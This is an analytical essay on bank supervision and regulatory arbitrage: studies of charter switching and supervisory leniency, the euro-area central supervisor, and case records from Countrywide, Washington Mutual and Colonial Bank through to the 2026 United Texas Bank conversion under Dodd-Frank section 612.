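Rosen's and Rezende's results conflict less than they seem to. Rosen included moves between the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which leave the state supervisor in place, while Rezende counted only changes of charter, which replace every supervisor that rates the bank. Rosen's data also end in 2003. Risky property loans can be profitable for years before they go bad, and banks that switched between 2003 and 2006 faced a severe test soon afterwards. The two may also disagree about what Rosen's figures show. Rosen's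 summary says that the risk of failure does not rise, but according to Rezende, the same study found that banks switching after 1991 were more likely to fail. Rezende adds that Rosen did not take this as proof that switching was the cause.

On balance, the evidence suggests that some banks switch supervisors for good business reasons, but that new supervisors tend to rate them too generously. A bank could gain from both the switch itself and the generous rating.

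### When Congress replaced the supervisor

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that supervised thrifts, and moved those institutions to new supervisors. The change affected 10 percent of US depository institutions, according to Chicago Booth's *2017 - 18 Year in Review*. Because the institutions did not choose to move, studying this change avoids much of the selection problem found in studies of banks that switch supervisors voluntarily.

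In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) found that the new supervisors were stricter than the OTS had been. They also found that the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent on average, even though stricter supervisors might be expected to discourage lending by forcing banks to admit losses and hold more capital. The increase was concentrated in well-capitalized banks, especially those that changed their management practices after the new supervisors took over. Granja and Leuz suggest that strict supervision can push a bank to correct weaknesses in its management and lending, and that better-run banks then lend more.

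CSBS raised the question of whether harsher supervisors are merely harsher, but at these banks strictness seems to have uncovered real problems. The result also supports the view that the OTS had been too lenient, because the supervisor changed while the banks stayed much the same. However, replacing one agency with another differs from adding a second, and the change does not explain why the OTS had been lenient.

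### Reasons for leniency

Agarwal and colleagues examined why state supervisors were more lenient. Their early draft described these supervisors as captured, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors called insulting and unsupported by "a single piece of evidence". In the 2013 version, they test three explanations: that state supervisors want to protect the local economy, that they lack resources, and that they are corrupt or captured.

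There is strong evidence that concern for the local economy helps explain the gap between federal and state ratings. The gap was about 50 percent larger when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent larger when growth in house prices was one standard deviation lower. A state supervisor may reasonably fear that a harsh rating will lead to a bank's closure or its sale to an outsider when losing jobs and credit would hurt the state most.

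Resources also seem to matter. The gap was smaller in states with more experienced examiners, and weaker evidence suggests that training reduces it. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

To measure corruption, the researchers used each state's record of convictions of public officials, the strength of its laws on integrity in government and the quality of its institutions. None of these was clearly related to leniency. A fourth measure, state and local spending per person, was related to it, with an effect about as large as that of unemployment. Some economists regard high spending as a sign of conditions in which corruption can thrive, but it could reflect many other things, and Agarwal and colleagues draw no conclusion about capture from it.

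Agarwal and colleagues tested the "revolving door", the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. They used résumés from a networking website to find what share of each state's examiners later worked in finance. The share was lower in the most lenient states, though it should have been highest there if the hope of a job made examiners lenient. They suggest that the financial industry hires capable examiners, and that capable examiners are stricter.

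This counts against the simplest version of the revolving-door theory, but the test compares whole states, so it cannot show whether an examiner who joined a particular bank had been soft on that bank, as the examiner of the developer's loans was. If job prospects softened examiners equally in every state, the comparison would miss the effect. Conviction records also provide no evidence about examiners whom a bank has persuaded in good faith.

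Leniency meant to protect local jobs is also hard to classify. A state supervisor who spares a bank for the sake of its borrowers and employees serves part of the public, though possibly at the expense of the national insurance fund. This isn't capture if the supervisor is acting for those people and not for the bank. But the two motives can look identical, because a bank that wants leniency will point to the jobs at stake.

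Fees give state supervisors another motive to be lenient. When JPMorgan Chase took a national charter in 2004, the New York Banking Department lost 27 percent of its revenue, according to Rosen. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on what each bank paid, but they found that state supervisors were more lenient with larger banks, which pay more. Larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this finding fits all three explanations.

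New supervisors can be lenient because they know too little about a bank. The OCC gave Vineyard Bank a rating of 2 when it applied to become a national bank in 2006. An OCC official later told auditors that the agency had not known about steps the bank's previous supervisors had taken to address its problems, and that knowing about them would have affected the rating. Silverton Bank became a national bank in 2007 with a 2, although OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses. The OCC did not fully examine it until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last full examination and five months later than the rules allowed. It then lowered the rating to 5. Both banks failed in 2009. Rezende, who describes the two cases, notes that the auditors' report on Vineyard does not suggest the OCC overlooked the bank's weaknesses on purpose.

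## Comparisons of supervision across countries

Measures of corruption did little to explain which US state supervisors were lenient, but a second supervisor may be more useful in countries where officials often take bribes. Fraccaroli's *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* tested this idea with data on 116 countries from 1970 to 2016. In some countries the central bank alone supervised banks, in others a separate agency did, and in others the two shared the work. Shared supervision was the least common arrangement in 2016, used by 13 percent of the countries.

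The outcome was the share of a country's bank loans that supervisors class as nonperforming. Banks that have captured their supervisor can take more risks, so more of their loans should go bad. If two supervisors are harder to capture than one, sharing supervision should reduce bad loans most where capture is a serious threat. Fraccaroli measured that threat with an index of how much people believe officials use public power for private gain.

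Fraccaroli compared each country with itself over time. Bad loans were 7.4 percentage points lower when supervision was shared. Allowing for worldwide changes from year to year reduced the difference to 5.2 points and left it only weakly significant. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the difference was 0.2 points and could easily be due to chance, but in other countries it was 9.8 points.

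Fraccaroli then split the countries into a more corrupt half and a less corrupt half. The table shows the difference in bad loans, in percentage points, from a less corrupt country with a single supervisor.

| | One supervisor | Two supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Less corrupt half | 0 (baseline) | −1.4 |
| More corrupt half | +2.3 | −5.1 |

Only the −5.1 differs clearly from the baseline. In the more corrupt half, the gap between one and two supervisors is 7.4 points, which shrinks to 4.6 after allowing for banking crises, credit growth, the quality of government and several other factors. When the analysis uses the corruption index itself instead of two halves, each extra point of corruption, roughly one standard deviation, increases the benefit of sharing by 5.1 points, a highly significant result. However, when Fraccaroli divided the countries into quarters, the analysis produced no estimate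 for shared supervision in the most corrupt quarter, where a second supervisor ought to help most.

### Few reforms and uncertain figures

Fraccaroli stresses that these are correlations. Bad loans might lead a government to reform supervision, though Fraccaroli considers this a minor problem because countries seldom reform it. But the rarity of reform also leaves few cases to learn from. The main regressions compare each country with itself over time, so the estimate depends on countries that changed their arrangement. Fraccaroli lists 14 countries that began or stopped sharing supervision after 1998. The regressions use about 1,500 yearly observations from 101 countries, or 15 years per country on average, so they leave out much of the period since 1970.

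The result for more corrupt countries probably depends on a few of them, such as China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Thailand. China created a separate banking regulator in 2003, while its government was also spending public money to clear bad loans from the large state banks. South Korea began sharing supervision in 1999, soon after the Asian financial crisis pushed up bad loans. Bad loans would probably have fallen in both countries regardless of who supervised the banks.

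The list includes the United States as having shared supervision throughout, but Fraccaroli later excluded it as a special case. The exclusion should make little difference, because a country that never changed its arrangement provides little evidence about the effect of changing it.

Supervisors also influence which loans count as bad, so a low bad-loan figure could result from capture. Agarwal and colleagues found that US banks reported more overdue loans to the stricter supervisor. Fraccaroli therefore also looked at bank capital, expecting captured supervisors to let banks hold less. Capital ratios were 2.1 to 4.3 points higher in more corrupt countries with shared supervision, but the result was no longer clear after Fraccaroli added the last set of controls. Higher ratios are also weak evidence against capture, because a bank that hides its losses overstates its capital. Barth and colleagues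 (2002), whom Fraccaroli cites, found lower capital ratios in countries with several supervisors.

Fraccaroli counts supervision as shared only when both supervisors are responsible for the soundness of individual banks, whereas in the formal models each supervisor checks a different aspect of the bank. The United Kingdom does not qualify because one agency checks banks' soundness and another checks their conduct. France does not qualify because the governor of the central bank chairs the supervisory agency. The test is therefore closer to one of overlapping jurisdiction than of split tasks. The data also do not record whether either supervisor could act against a bank alone or needed the other's agreement.

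### Banks that cross borders

An international bank can choose among countries much as a US bank chooses between charters. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) examined how much banks from 26 mostly rich countries lent to and invested in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These loans and investments grew faster when the home country's rules on capital and permitted activities were stricter than the receiving country's. Data on 301 large banks showed a similar pattern in where they opened branches and subsidiaries.

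However, light rules alone attracted little money. The effect was considerably stronger in receiving countries with advanced economies and good legal protection for property and creditors. Houston and colleagues see this as a reason to worry less about a race to the bottom, although they still think arbitrage could undermine attempts to limit risk. Governments may also change their rules in response to flows of money. The results held up under several checks for this, but Houston and colleagues do not claim to have ruled it out.

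Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross‐Border Bank Acquisitions*, also found that buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than their targets, based on 916 cross-border purchases of banks between 1995 and 2012. But the targets' share prices rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, and Taboada adds that buyers did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. Karolyi and Taboada therefore call the arbitrage benign. The buyers may be escaping needlessly costly rules, and the banks they buy may benefit from ties to a stricter system.

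Share prices are a poor test of whether the public benefits, since shareholders can gain from risks that fall on a deposit insurer. More relevant evidence comes from a draft of the paper, in which Karolyi and Taboada (2013) found no sign that comparable banks contributed more to the risk of a general banking crisis around the time of these deals. The second explanation also differs from ordinary forum shopping, because the purchased bank gains an extra supervisor if the buyer's home supervisor oversees the whole group.

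Under cooperation agreements, a banking group's home-country supervisor and the supervisor of a foreign subsidiary may exchange information or inspect the bank jointly. These agreements typically cover only about a quarter of a group's operations. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) found in *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* that groups respond by moving lending and risk to subsidiaries that the agreements do not cover.

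In *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (2025), the same three economists used 1,617 large loans, each made jointly by a group of banks, to study who benefits from the shift. When agreements covered more of a banking group's operations elsewhere, its uncovered subsidiaries lent more and charged less. The extra credit went mainly to sound companies that the group already knew, and borrowers invested more and earned higher profits. A country with lax supervision may therefore have good reason not to cooperate, even if its laxity endangers banks elsewhere. The economists also note that most earlier studies find arbitrage harmful to financial stability. One exception is Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada (2023), whose *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk* found that arbitrage made banking systems in the receiving countries safer.

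The cooperation studies suggest that banks find it harder to hide risk when their supervisors exchange information. Governments have to weigh this benefit against the formal models' finding that keeping supervisors honest costs more once they share findings.

### The euro area's central supervisor

*Cross-border supervisory cooperation* (Beck, 2024) points out that most cooperation between countries falls short of what the euro area has done. In November 2014 the ECB took over the supervision of about 130 large banks, mainly those with more than €30 billion in assets, under the Single Supervisory Mechanism. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller ones. Each large bank now answers to a joint team of ECB and national staff, whose leader must come from another country.

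Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, compared central and national supervisors in Germany by studying 43 banks, of which 29 moved to the ECB and 14 stayed with the national authorities. All of the banks estimated the risk of their loans with their own models, which a supervisor had to approve. The models produce a risk weight, the percentage of a loan that counts when the supervisor works out how much capital the bank needs. A lenient supervisor can therefore let a bank hold less capital without changing any rule.

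Many German companies borrowed from both groups of banks, so Haselmann and colleagues could compare how two banks rated the same company at the same time. After the reform, risk weights at the banks that moved rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those at the banks that stayed. Risk weights had averaged about 47 percent, so the banks that moved needed roughly 15 percent more capital for the same loan. Loan losses did not clearly change, which suggests that supervision had become stricter, not that the loans had become riskier.

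The banks that moved to ECB supervision were larger, and something else might have affected large banks at the time. But the ECB was short of staff at first, and the teams for its smaller banks consisted mostly of national supervisors. Leaving out the smaller banks raises the estimate to 8.4 points. Among banks of similar size, risk weights also rose more where the supervisory team had a smaller share of German supervisors.

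Before the reform, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same company, although they lost slightly more on those loans. The difference disappeared under the ECB. Haselmann and colleagues suspect that supervisors had favored large banks out of self-interest, perhaps because these banks could offer better jobs or spend more on lobbying. Supervisors who wanted to protect the local economy would probably have favored troubled banks, and there was no sign of that. In the US evidence, by contrast, leniency increased with unemployment. However, the study contains no direct evidence of favors, and supervisors may simply have trusted the large banks' more sophisticated models.

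Stricter supervision of large banks also pushed risk towards smaller ones. Banks that moved to ECB supervision cut their lending to the same company by about 10 percent relative to banks that stayed with national supervisors, and cut it further for risky companies. Smaller banks also took over many of the riskier corporate bonds. Risk could shift without any bank switching to a more lenient supervisor, because borrowers could go to a bank that already had one. Companies that had relied entirely on the larger banks ended up with about 2.5 percent fewer employees than those that had relied on smaller banks.

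Using data from 15 European credit registers, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues found in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking* that central supervision reduced lending to high-risk firms but increased it to firms that were up to date on their loans.

The EU could face the same problem outside banking. Carmassi, Evrard and colleagues (2026), in *One market, one supervision*, report that national authorities still do most of the supervision of asset managers, crypto-asset companies and market infrastructure such as exchanges. They favor more integration and would use size and cross-border activity, among other criteria, to decide which firms it covers. The German results suggest that if only large firms move to a central supervisor, some of the risk will move to the firms that remain under national supervision.

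### Why local supervisors may look less closely

A central supervisor still needs information from people near the bank. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, model a system in which local supervisors inspect banks and must report whatever they find to a central agency, which decides how to respond. The local supervisors are more reluctant to intervene than the agency, perhaps because banks have partly captured them, and they can inspect less so that they have less to report.

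In a simplified example, 40 percent of banks are reckless, 30 percent are somewhat too risky and the rest are safe. A local supervisor gains 10 when somebody acts against a reckless bank, but loses 5 when somebody acts against a somewhat risky one. Detecting a bank's condition with probability e lowers her payoff by 5e², so her best choice of e is one-tenth of the average value of detection to her.

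If she makes the decisions herself, she acts only against reckless banks. Detection is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she chooses a probability of 0.4. A stricter central agency would act against both kinds of bank, which lowers the value of detection to 4 − (0.3 × 5) = 2.5 and the probability she chooses to 0.25.

The stricter standard also leads some of the somewhat risky banks to give up and become reckless, because they can no longer meet it at a reasonable cost. If two-thirds of the somewhat risky banks do this, 60 percent of banks are reckless and 10 percent are somewhat risky. Detection is then worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 to the inspector, and she inspects more thoroughly than before the agency took over. But if she disagreed with the agency so strongly that each unwanted intervention was a loss of 40 to her instead of 5, the probability of detection would fall to 0.2.

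Carletti and colleagues also conclude that central control always brings stricter standards, but that local supervisors collect less information if their aims differ enough from the center's. Banks may then take more risk overall, because they are less likely to be caught. Joint inspection teams and the ECB's right to take over direct supervision of any bank are partial remedies.

Haselmann and colleagues found some signs of lost information in Germany. They scored how well banks' models ranked borrowers by risk, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that stayed with national supervisors, but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks that moved. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the scores measure the quality of the banks' models, not how thoroughly supervisors inspected them.

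### Germany's two supervisors

The German results are a problem for the claim that two supervisors deter capture, because Germany already had two. Its central bank, the Bundesbank, and a separate agency, BaFin, both supervised banks before the reform, and Fraccaroli counts the country as sharing supervision from 1970 onwards. The two supervisors still treated large banks leniently. This is consistent with Fraccaroli's finding that sharing makes no clear difference in less corrupt countries, but also suggests such countries can have a problem that a corruption index does not detect. The two German supervisors may both have sympathized with large national banks. If so, a third German supervisor would have helped little, whereas the ECB brought in outsiders.

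The euro-area reform also shows how much the country comparison depends on its categories. Fraccaroli's list has Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta sharing supervision from 2015, because the ECB joined a national agency there. The ECB also took over supervision of Spain's large banks, but Spain is not on the list for those years because its national supervisor was already a central bank.

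The German study also weakens Fraccaroli's check on bank capital. A capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, so the ratio looks better when a supervisor accepts low risk weights. A bank with €5 of capital for every €100 of loans has a ratio of 10.7 percent if the average risk weight is 46.8 percent, but only 9.3 percent if a stricter supervisor raises the weight by 7.1 percentage points. The higher ratios that Fraccaroli found under shared supervision could reflect safer banks or more lenient supervisors.

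## Case records: supervisor shopping and agencies under one political superior

Investigators who can read emails and draft orders sometimes find out why a supervisor was lenient, which statistics on bad loans and capital can't show. The US bank failures of 2008 and 2009 led to several official inquiries. Because these covered only failed banks, they can show how forum shopping works but not how often it does harm.

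### Countrywide and Washington Mutual

Two of the best-known cases involve the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which the Dodd-Frank Act later abolished. Congress created the OTS within the Treasury Department in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a Senate subcommittee led by Democrat Carl Levin and Republican Tom Coburn. Like the OCC, the OTS was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised.

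Countrywide Financial, then a giant mortgage lender, exchanged its national bank charter for a thrift charter in spring 2007. *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), a newspaper investigation reposted by wbusinessnews, reported that Countrywide felt pressured by its existing supervisors and that the OTS promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending. The OTS also had looser capital requirements than the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to HousingWire's *Countrywide’s Move to Thrift Underscores Expected Impact of Industry Regulation*.

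The timing fits forum shopping, but the motive is an inference. The switch also cannot explain most of Countrywide's losses. The company had made many of its worst loans in the preceding years, under its previous supervisors, and it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America in January 2008, less than a year after the switch.

Washington Mutual was already a thrift, so it did not have to switch to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It had more than $188 billion in insured deposits when it collapsed in September 2008. From 2004 on, the OTS repeatedly found serious problems in its lending, appraisals and risk management. Each time, the bank promised to fix them but did not. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that the OTS took no enforcement action to compel the fixes until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

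In the formal models, a captured supervisor hides what she finds. At Washington Mutual, the examiners reported their findings but their agency did not act on them, so paying examiners for each finding would not have solved the problem.

A second federal agency, the FDIC, had reason to act because it insured Washington Mutual's deposits. It had "backup" authority to examine insured banks that another agency supervised, but an agreement between the agencies limited this authority at banks with an overall rating of 1 or 2. The OTS rated Washington Mutual 2 until early 2008, and this generous rating helped to keep the FDIC out. The arrangement was close to what Gersen calls a "Mother-May-I" scheme, in which one agency needs the other's permission.

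The subcommittee found that the OTS resisted and at times impeded the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank. It cited internal documents, some of which appear in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Hearing 111-672, Volume 2*. The conduct is therefore well established, but the reason for it is less certain. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* says the subcommittee found that the OTS had long promoted the interests of the firms it regulated, and calls this regulatory capture. Dependence on fees gave the OTS a motive to favor those firms, but agencies also defend their territory for reasons unrelated to any bank, and OTS officials may have believed that Washington Mutual would keep its promises. Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture also requires evidence that the industry deliberately brought about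 the leniency.

### Colonial Bank

Colonial Bank, based in Alabama, changed its main federal supervisor three times in 11 years. It moved from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve in 1997, to the OCC in 2003 and back to the FDIC in June 2008. It failed 14 months after the last move, with $25.2 billion in assets. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Colonial Bank, Montgomery, Alabama* (2010) put the insurance fund's expected loss at $3.8 billion.

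The OCC had given Colonial an overall rating of 2 for years. During an examination that began in August 2007, the OCC decided to propose a downgrade to 3 and drafted a cease and desist order, which legally requires a bank to stop or correct certain practices. The draft dealt mainly with Colonial's mortgage warehouse business, which provided short-term funding to mortgage companies. Alabama's banking department approved the new charter before the OCC imposed the order, and the OCC then lost its authority over the bank. The FDIC was about to become the bank's federal supervisor, but the law gave it no part in reviewing the application.

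The new supervisors lowered the bank's rating to 3 in September 2008, three months after the switch, as the OCC had planned to do. They reached an informal agreement with the bank in December. In June 2009, a year after the switch, they lowered the rating to 4 and issued a formal order.

OCC officials believe that Colonial's switch delayed action. But the FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that "in broad terms" the switch did not appear to have significantly delayed effective supervision, because the FDIC and the Alabama department had met promptly with the OCC and followed up on its concerns. It added that without those efforts Colonial would have had an opportunity to avoid supervisory action.

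Figures in the same review partly support the OCC. Colonial's mortgage warehouse business grew from $3.3 billion at the end of 2007 to $5.2 billion in June 2009, and the FDIC attributed losses of about $1.7 billion to it. The new supervisors scheduled a review of the business for July 2008. They ordered the bank to stop dealing with its largest warehouse customer, the mortgage company Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, only in August 2009, after federal agents had searched both firms' offices.

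In 2011 a jury convicted that company's chairman of a fraud that prosecutors traced back to 2002. The fraud therefore continued while the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC supervised the bank in turn. The OCC's draft order would have required clearer responsibility for the accuracy of the warehouse business's data, but nobody knows whether that would have exposed the fraud.

The FDIC had also monitored Colonial as a backup regulator from 2004 to 2008. Its staff mostly read the OCC's examination reports and other financial data, and their view of the bank's risks matched the OCC's. This agreement offers little reassurance, because a regulator that works from another's reports will tend to repeat the other's mistakes.

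Alabama's regulators told the inspector general that supervisors had tried for years to limit Colonial's property lending, and that this came across as micromanagement. Defenders of charter choice have this complaint in mind when they call it an escape valve. But a bank with a dangerous business would make the same complaint about a competent supervisor as a sound bank would about an overbearing one.

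### Section 612 and its exception

In July 2009, a month before Colonial failed, the joint council of bank supervisors issued a policy statement to discourage banks from switching charters to escape a downgrade or an enforcement action. Congress wrote part of this policy into law in 2010, in section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which generally prohibits a bank from switching between a state and a national charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a less formal agreement about a significant problem.

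Under the exception, the agency that wants to accept the bank must send the supervisor that issued the order a written notice with a plan for dealing with the bank's problems. The bank may switch only if the old supervisor does not object to the switch or the plan within 30 days, and the new supervisor must then carry out the plan. In their *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the state supervisors' association CSBS said they expected exceptions to be rare and generally limited to cases where the bank had already substantially dealt with the problems or its circumstances had changed, for instance because it had new owners or managers.

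Before this law, a troubled bank that wanted to switch supervisors needed approval only from the new one. Now its old supervisor can also block the switch by objecting, so the rule is closer to requiring every supervisor's consent, rather than any one's.

The prohibition would not have stopped Colonial in 2008, however, because the OCC had only drafted its order. In such a case, section 612 requires the old supervisor to warn the new one about any proceedings likely to lead to an order soon, and to share its files. The new supervisor then decides whether to accept the bank, following the broader but weaker 2009 policy. A bank that expects an order therefore has a reason to apply before it is issued. The section also doesn't apply when a state bank joins or leaves the Federal Reserve System. Such a move changes the bank's federal supervisor but not its state one, as Colonial's did in 1997.

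### United Texas Bank

The exception attracted public attention in 2026, when the Dallas-based United Texas Bank used it. The bank served crypto companies and held accounts for foreign banks. An examination dated May 2023 found significant deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering controls, corporate governance, and board oversight. On August 29, 2024, the bank consented to the Federal Reserve and Texas Department of Banking's *Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* (2024), which stated that the bank had begun to strengthen its controls.

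In November 2025, with that order still in force, the bank applied to the OCC for a national charter. The OCC approved it on May 15, 2026, for largely procedural reasons set out in *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026). The application met the legal requirements for a conversion, the OCC had sent its plan to the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking, and both had replied that they did not object.

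The OCC attached conditions to the conversion. Before converting, the bank had to adopt standard agreements with its foreign bank customers that disclosed any other banks using those customers' accounts, limited how many could do so, and set consequences for failing to fix problems. Within three business days of converting, the bank had to consent to a new order with corrective measures "substantively similar" to those in the old one.

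There is a reasonable case for the approval. The bank would not escape its obligations, because the OCC could enforce the new order as the old supervisors had enforced theirs. The bank also appears to have changed its management. Greg Quarles signed the 2024 order as chief executive, and by 2026 the bank's critics were quoting Scott Beck in that role. But the OCC's letter does not cite a change in management or claim that the bank had substantially dealt with its problems, the two circumstances the agencies mentioned in 2012.

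The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on the same day that it objected to neither the conversion nor the plan. Governor Barr dissented. In *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) argued that Congress designed section 612 to stop banks from shopping for charters to avoid tough supervision. He therefore thought regulators should grant exceptions only for compelling reasons, and he did not see one here, given the bank's serious problems with money laundering and terrorist financing.

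The bank became a national bank on June 12, and the OCC signed the new order four days later. Most of the order's articles require the bank to continue with plans that its earlier supervisors had approved. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2026) is stricter than the old order in some respects and more lenient in others.

| Subject | 2024 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' oversight of compliance | A plan with five elements | Four of the five; omits better reporting to the directors |
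| Corporate governance | A separate plan on the directors' qualifications, succession and the handling of problems | No separate article |
| Program against money laundering | Fix the problems found in an outside review of July 2024 | Fix the problems found in an examination that began in September 2025 |
| Checks on risky customers | Decide how much extra checking they need | The same, and enough to detect hidden users of accounts and foreign shell banks |
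| Changes to an approved plan | Need the supervisors' prior written approval | The directors amend it as needed, or as the OCC directs |

The third row shows that examiners were still finding problems two months before the bank applied to leave. The last row matters for capture because, under the new order, the OCC alone decides whether to accept the bank's plans or give it more time. Under the 2024 order, both the Federal Reserve and the Texas department had to agree.

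In a letter dated August 6, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on the OCC to revoke the charter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She argued that the bank did not meet the criteria for an exception, that its business with crypto companies made weak controls more dangerous, and that the approval would encourage other banks to change supervisors instead of fixing their problems. She also asked what progress the bank had shown and why the OCC had dropped the requirements on corporate governance. Under the 2012 statement, the OCC should already have explained any dropped requirement in the plan it sent to the old supervisors. American Banker's *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter* (2026) noted that regulators had recently encouraged a wave of new charters and narrowed the rules on money laundering.

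The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its own order on September 2 and announced this two days later without giving a reason. The decision does not necessarily mean that the bank had solved its problems, since the Federal Reserve was no longer its main supervisor and the OCC's order had replaced the old one.

### Why a veto may go unused

Three bodies could have stopped the conversion, and all three allowed it. Nothing in the public documents suggests that the bank had captured any of them. They may have judged that the OCC's plan was good enough. But the case shows that requiring several bodies to consent protects the public only if at least one is willing to refuse.

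A supervisor has several reasons not to object when a troubled bank wants to switch to another agency. If it objects, it remains responsible for the bank and takes the blame if the bank later fails. It also starts a quarrel with the other agency, whose cooperation it will need on other matters and which may one day be able to veto a move by a bank that the supervisor wants to attract. Most of the benefit of a well-judged objection goes to others, such as the insurance fund. This resembles the problem of examiners who leave the work to each other, except that the supervisor has already found the bank's troubles and only has to object.

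The 30-day limit makes it even easier for an agency to let a bank leave, because doing nothing is in effect agreeing. Congress could have required the old supervisor to approve the move in writing and give reasons. An agency that wanted to avoid a quarrel would then have had to defend its decision in public, as Barr did with the dissent.

The number of refusals would be a poor measure of how well the veto works, because the agencies encourage banks to discuss a planned switch before applying, and a firm supervisor can stop the switch then without issuing a formal objection. According to Warren's letter, regulators have approved only a few exceptions since 2010, which suggests that section 612 has discouraged some banks. The small number of exceptions does not show whether United Texas Bank was an unusually deserving case or the first of many.

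### Crypto licenses in the European Union

In the European Union, some regulators have been willing to object but have had no practical veto. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which began to apply to crypto service companies at the end of 2024, lets a company licensed in one member state serve customers in all 27. A company that wants French customers therefore needs approval from only one national regulator, which can be in any member state.

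Malta licensed several exchanges, including OKX and Crypto.com, within weeks of the new rules taking effect. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, then reviewed Malta's licensing of one unnamed company. In July 2025 it reported that the Maltese regulator had adequate staff and good expertise, but that its handling of the license only partially met expectations. Malta had granted the license before resolving some important matters, and ESMA recommended that it examine them.

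The review established that Malta had been too quick in one case, but not that Malta was competing for business or that any company had captured its regulator. Malta had regulated crypto companies under its own law since 2018, so it had more experience than most countries, which could also explain its speed.

In September 2025, the French, Italian and Austrian market regulators asked that ESMA directly supervise the largest crypto companies. Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, who chaired the French regulator, told Reuters that France did not rule out refusing to accept licenses from other member states. She compared this step to an "atomic weapon", because it would be legally complicated and would damage the single market. A threat so difficult and damaging to carry out is unlikely to influence the routine handling of license applications.

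Malta's regulator opposed the transfer of powers, arguing that it would add bureaucracy while the EU was trying to become more competitive. In December 2025 the European Commission nevertheless proposed that ESMA supervise crypto service companies. Companies would no longer be able to choose between national regulators, but they would also have only one regulator to win over.

### Coordination through the Treasury

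The separation between agencies also depends on who can instruct or dismiss their leaders. On February 18, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order extending White House control over agencies that Congress had set up to be independent. It required them to submit important rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covered its supervision and regulation of banks.

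In March, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained how the administration intended to use this influence over financial regulators. PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Seeks More Control Over FDIC and OCC* quotes him as wanting regulators "singing in unison from the same song sheet" through "coordination via Treasury", without merging the agencies. He planned to work through existing interagency bodies, such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Semafor reported, according to PYMNTS, that Treasury officials had concluded that merging the OCC and the FDIC would probably require an act of Congress.

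Karen Petrou's firm, Federal Financial Analytics, described this as a second way to consolidate bank regulation. The first is to change the law. In the second, one part of the government takes charge of what the agencies do but leaves their names and legal powers unchanged. The coordinating bodies cannot give orders to bank supervisors, but Petrou doubted Bessent would need them to. She also expected the Federal Reserve to give way on most supervisory questions to protect its independence on interest rates.

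There are good arguments for coordination. Agencies that write joint rules can take years to agree. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, complained at an event covered by Banking Dive that it should not take three years to work out how to protect banks against a risk regulators have already identified. Bessent agreed with bankers that supervision was opaque, subjective and needlessly restrictive, and a single policy might make it more predictable. Voters can also hold a president responsible for bank regulation more easily than several little-known agency heads.

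A common superior could even have helped in the cases from 2008, by ordering the OTS to let the FDIC's examiners into Washington Mutual or by telling the OTS and the OCC to stop competing for Countrywide. The OTS and the OCC already belonged to the Treasury, but federal law barred the Treasury secretary from intervening in their individual cases. Congress had shielded them from the secretary to keep politics out of supervision, which left nobody to settle their disputes.

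### Who can dismiss the regulators

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump was entitled to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without a legally recognized reason. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains that the majority began from the Constitution's text, which gives the executive power to the president. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of agencies like the FTC from dismissal without cause.

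The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, for alleged misconduct. The Court found that the administration had not given Cook a chance to answer the allegations, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) attributes the exception to national banks' long history of independence and describes it as possibly the only one.

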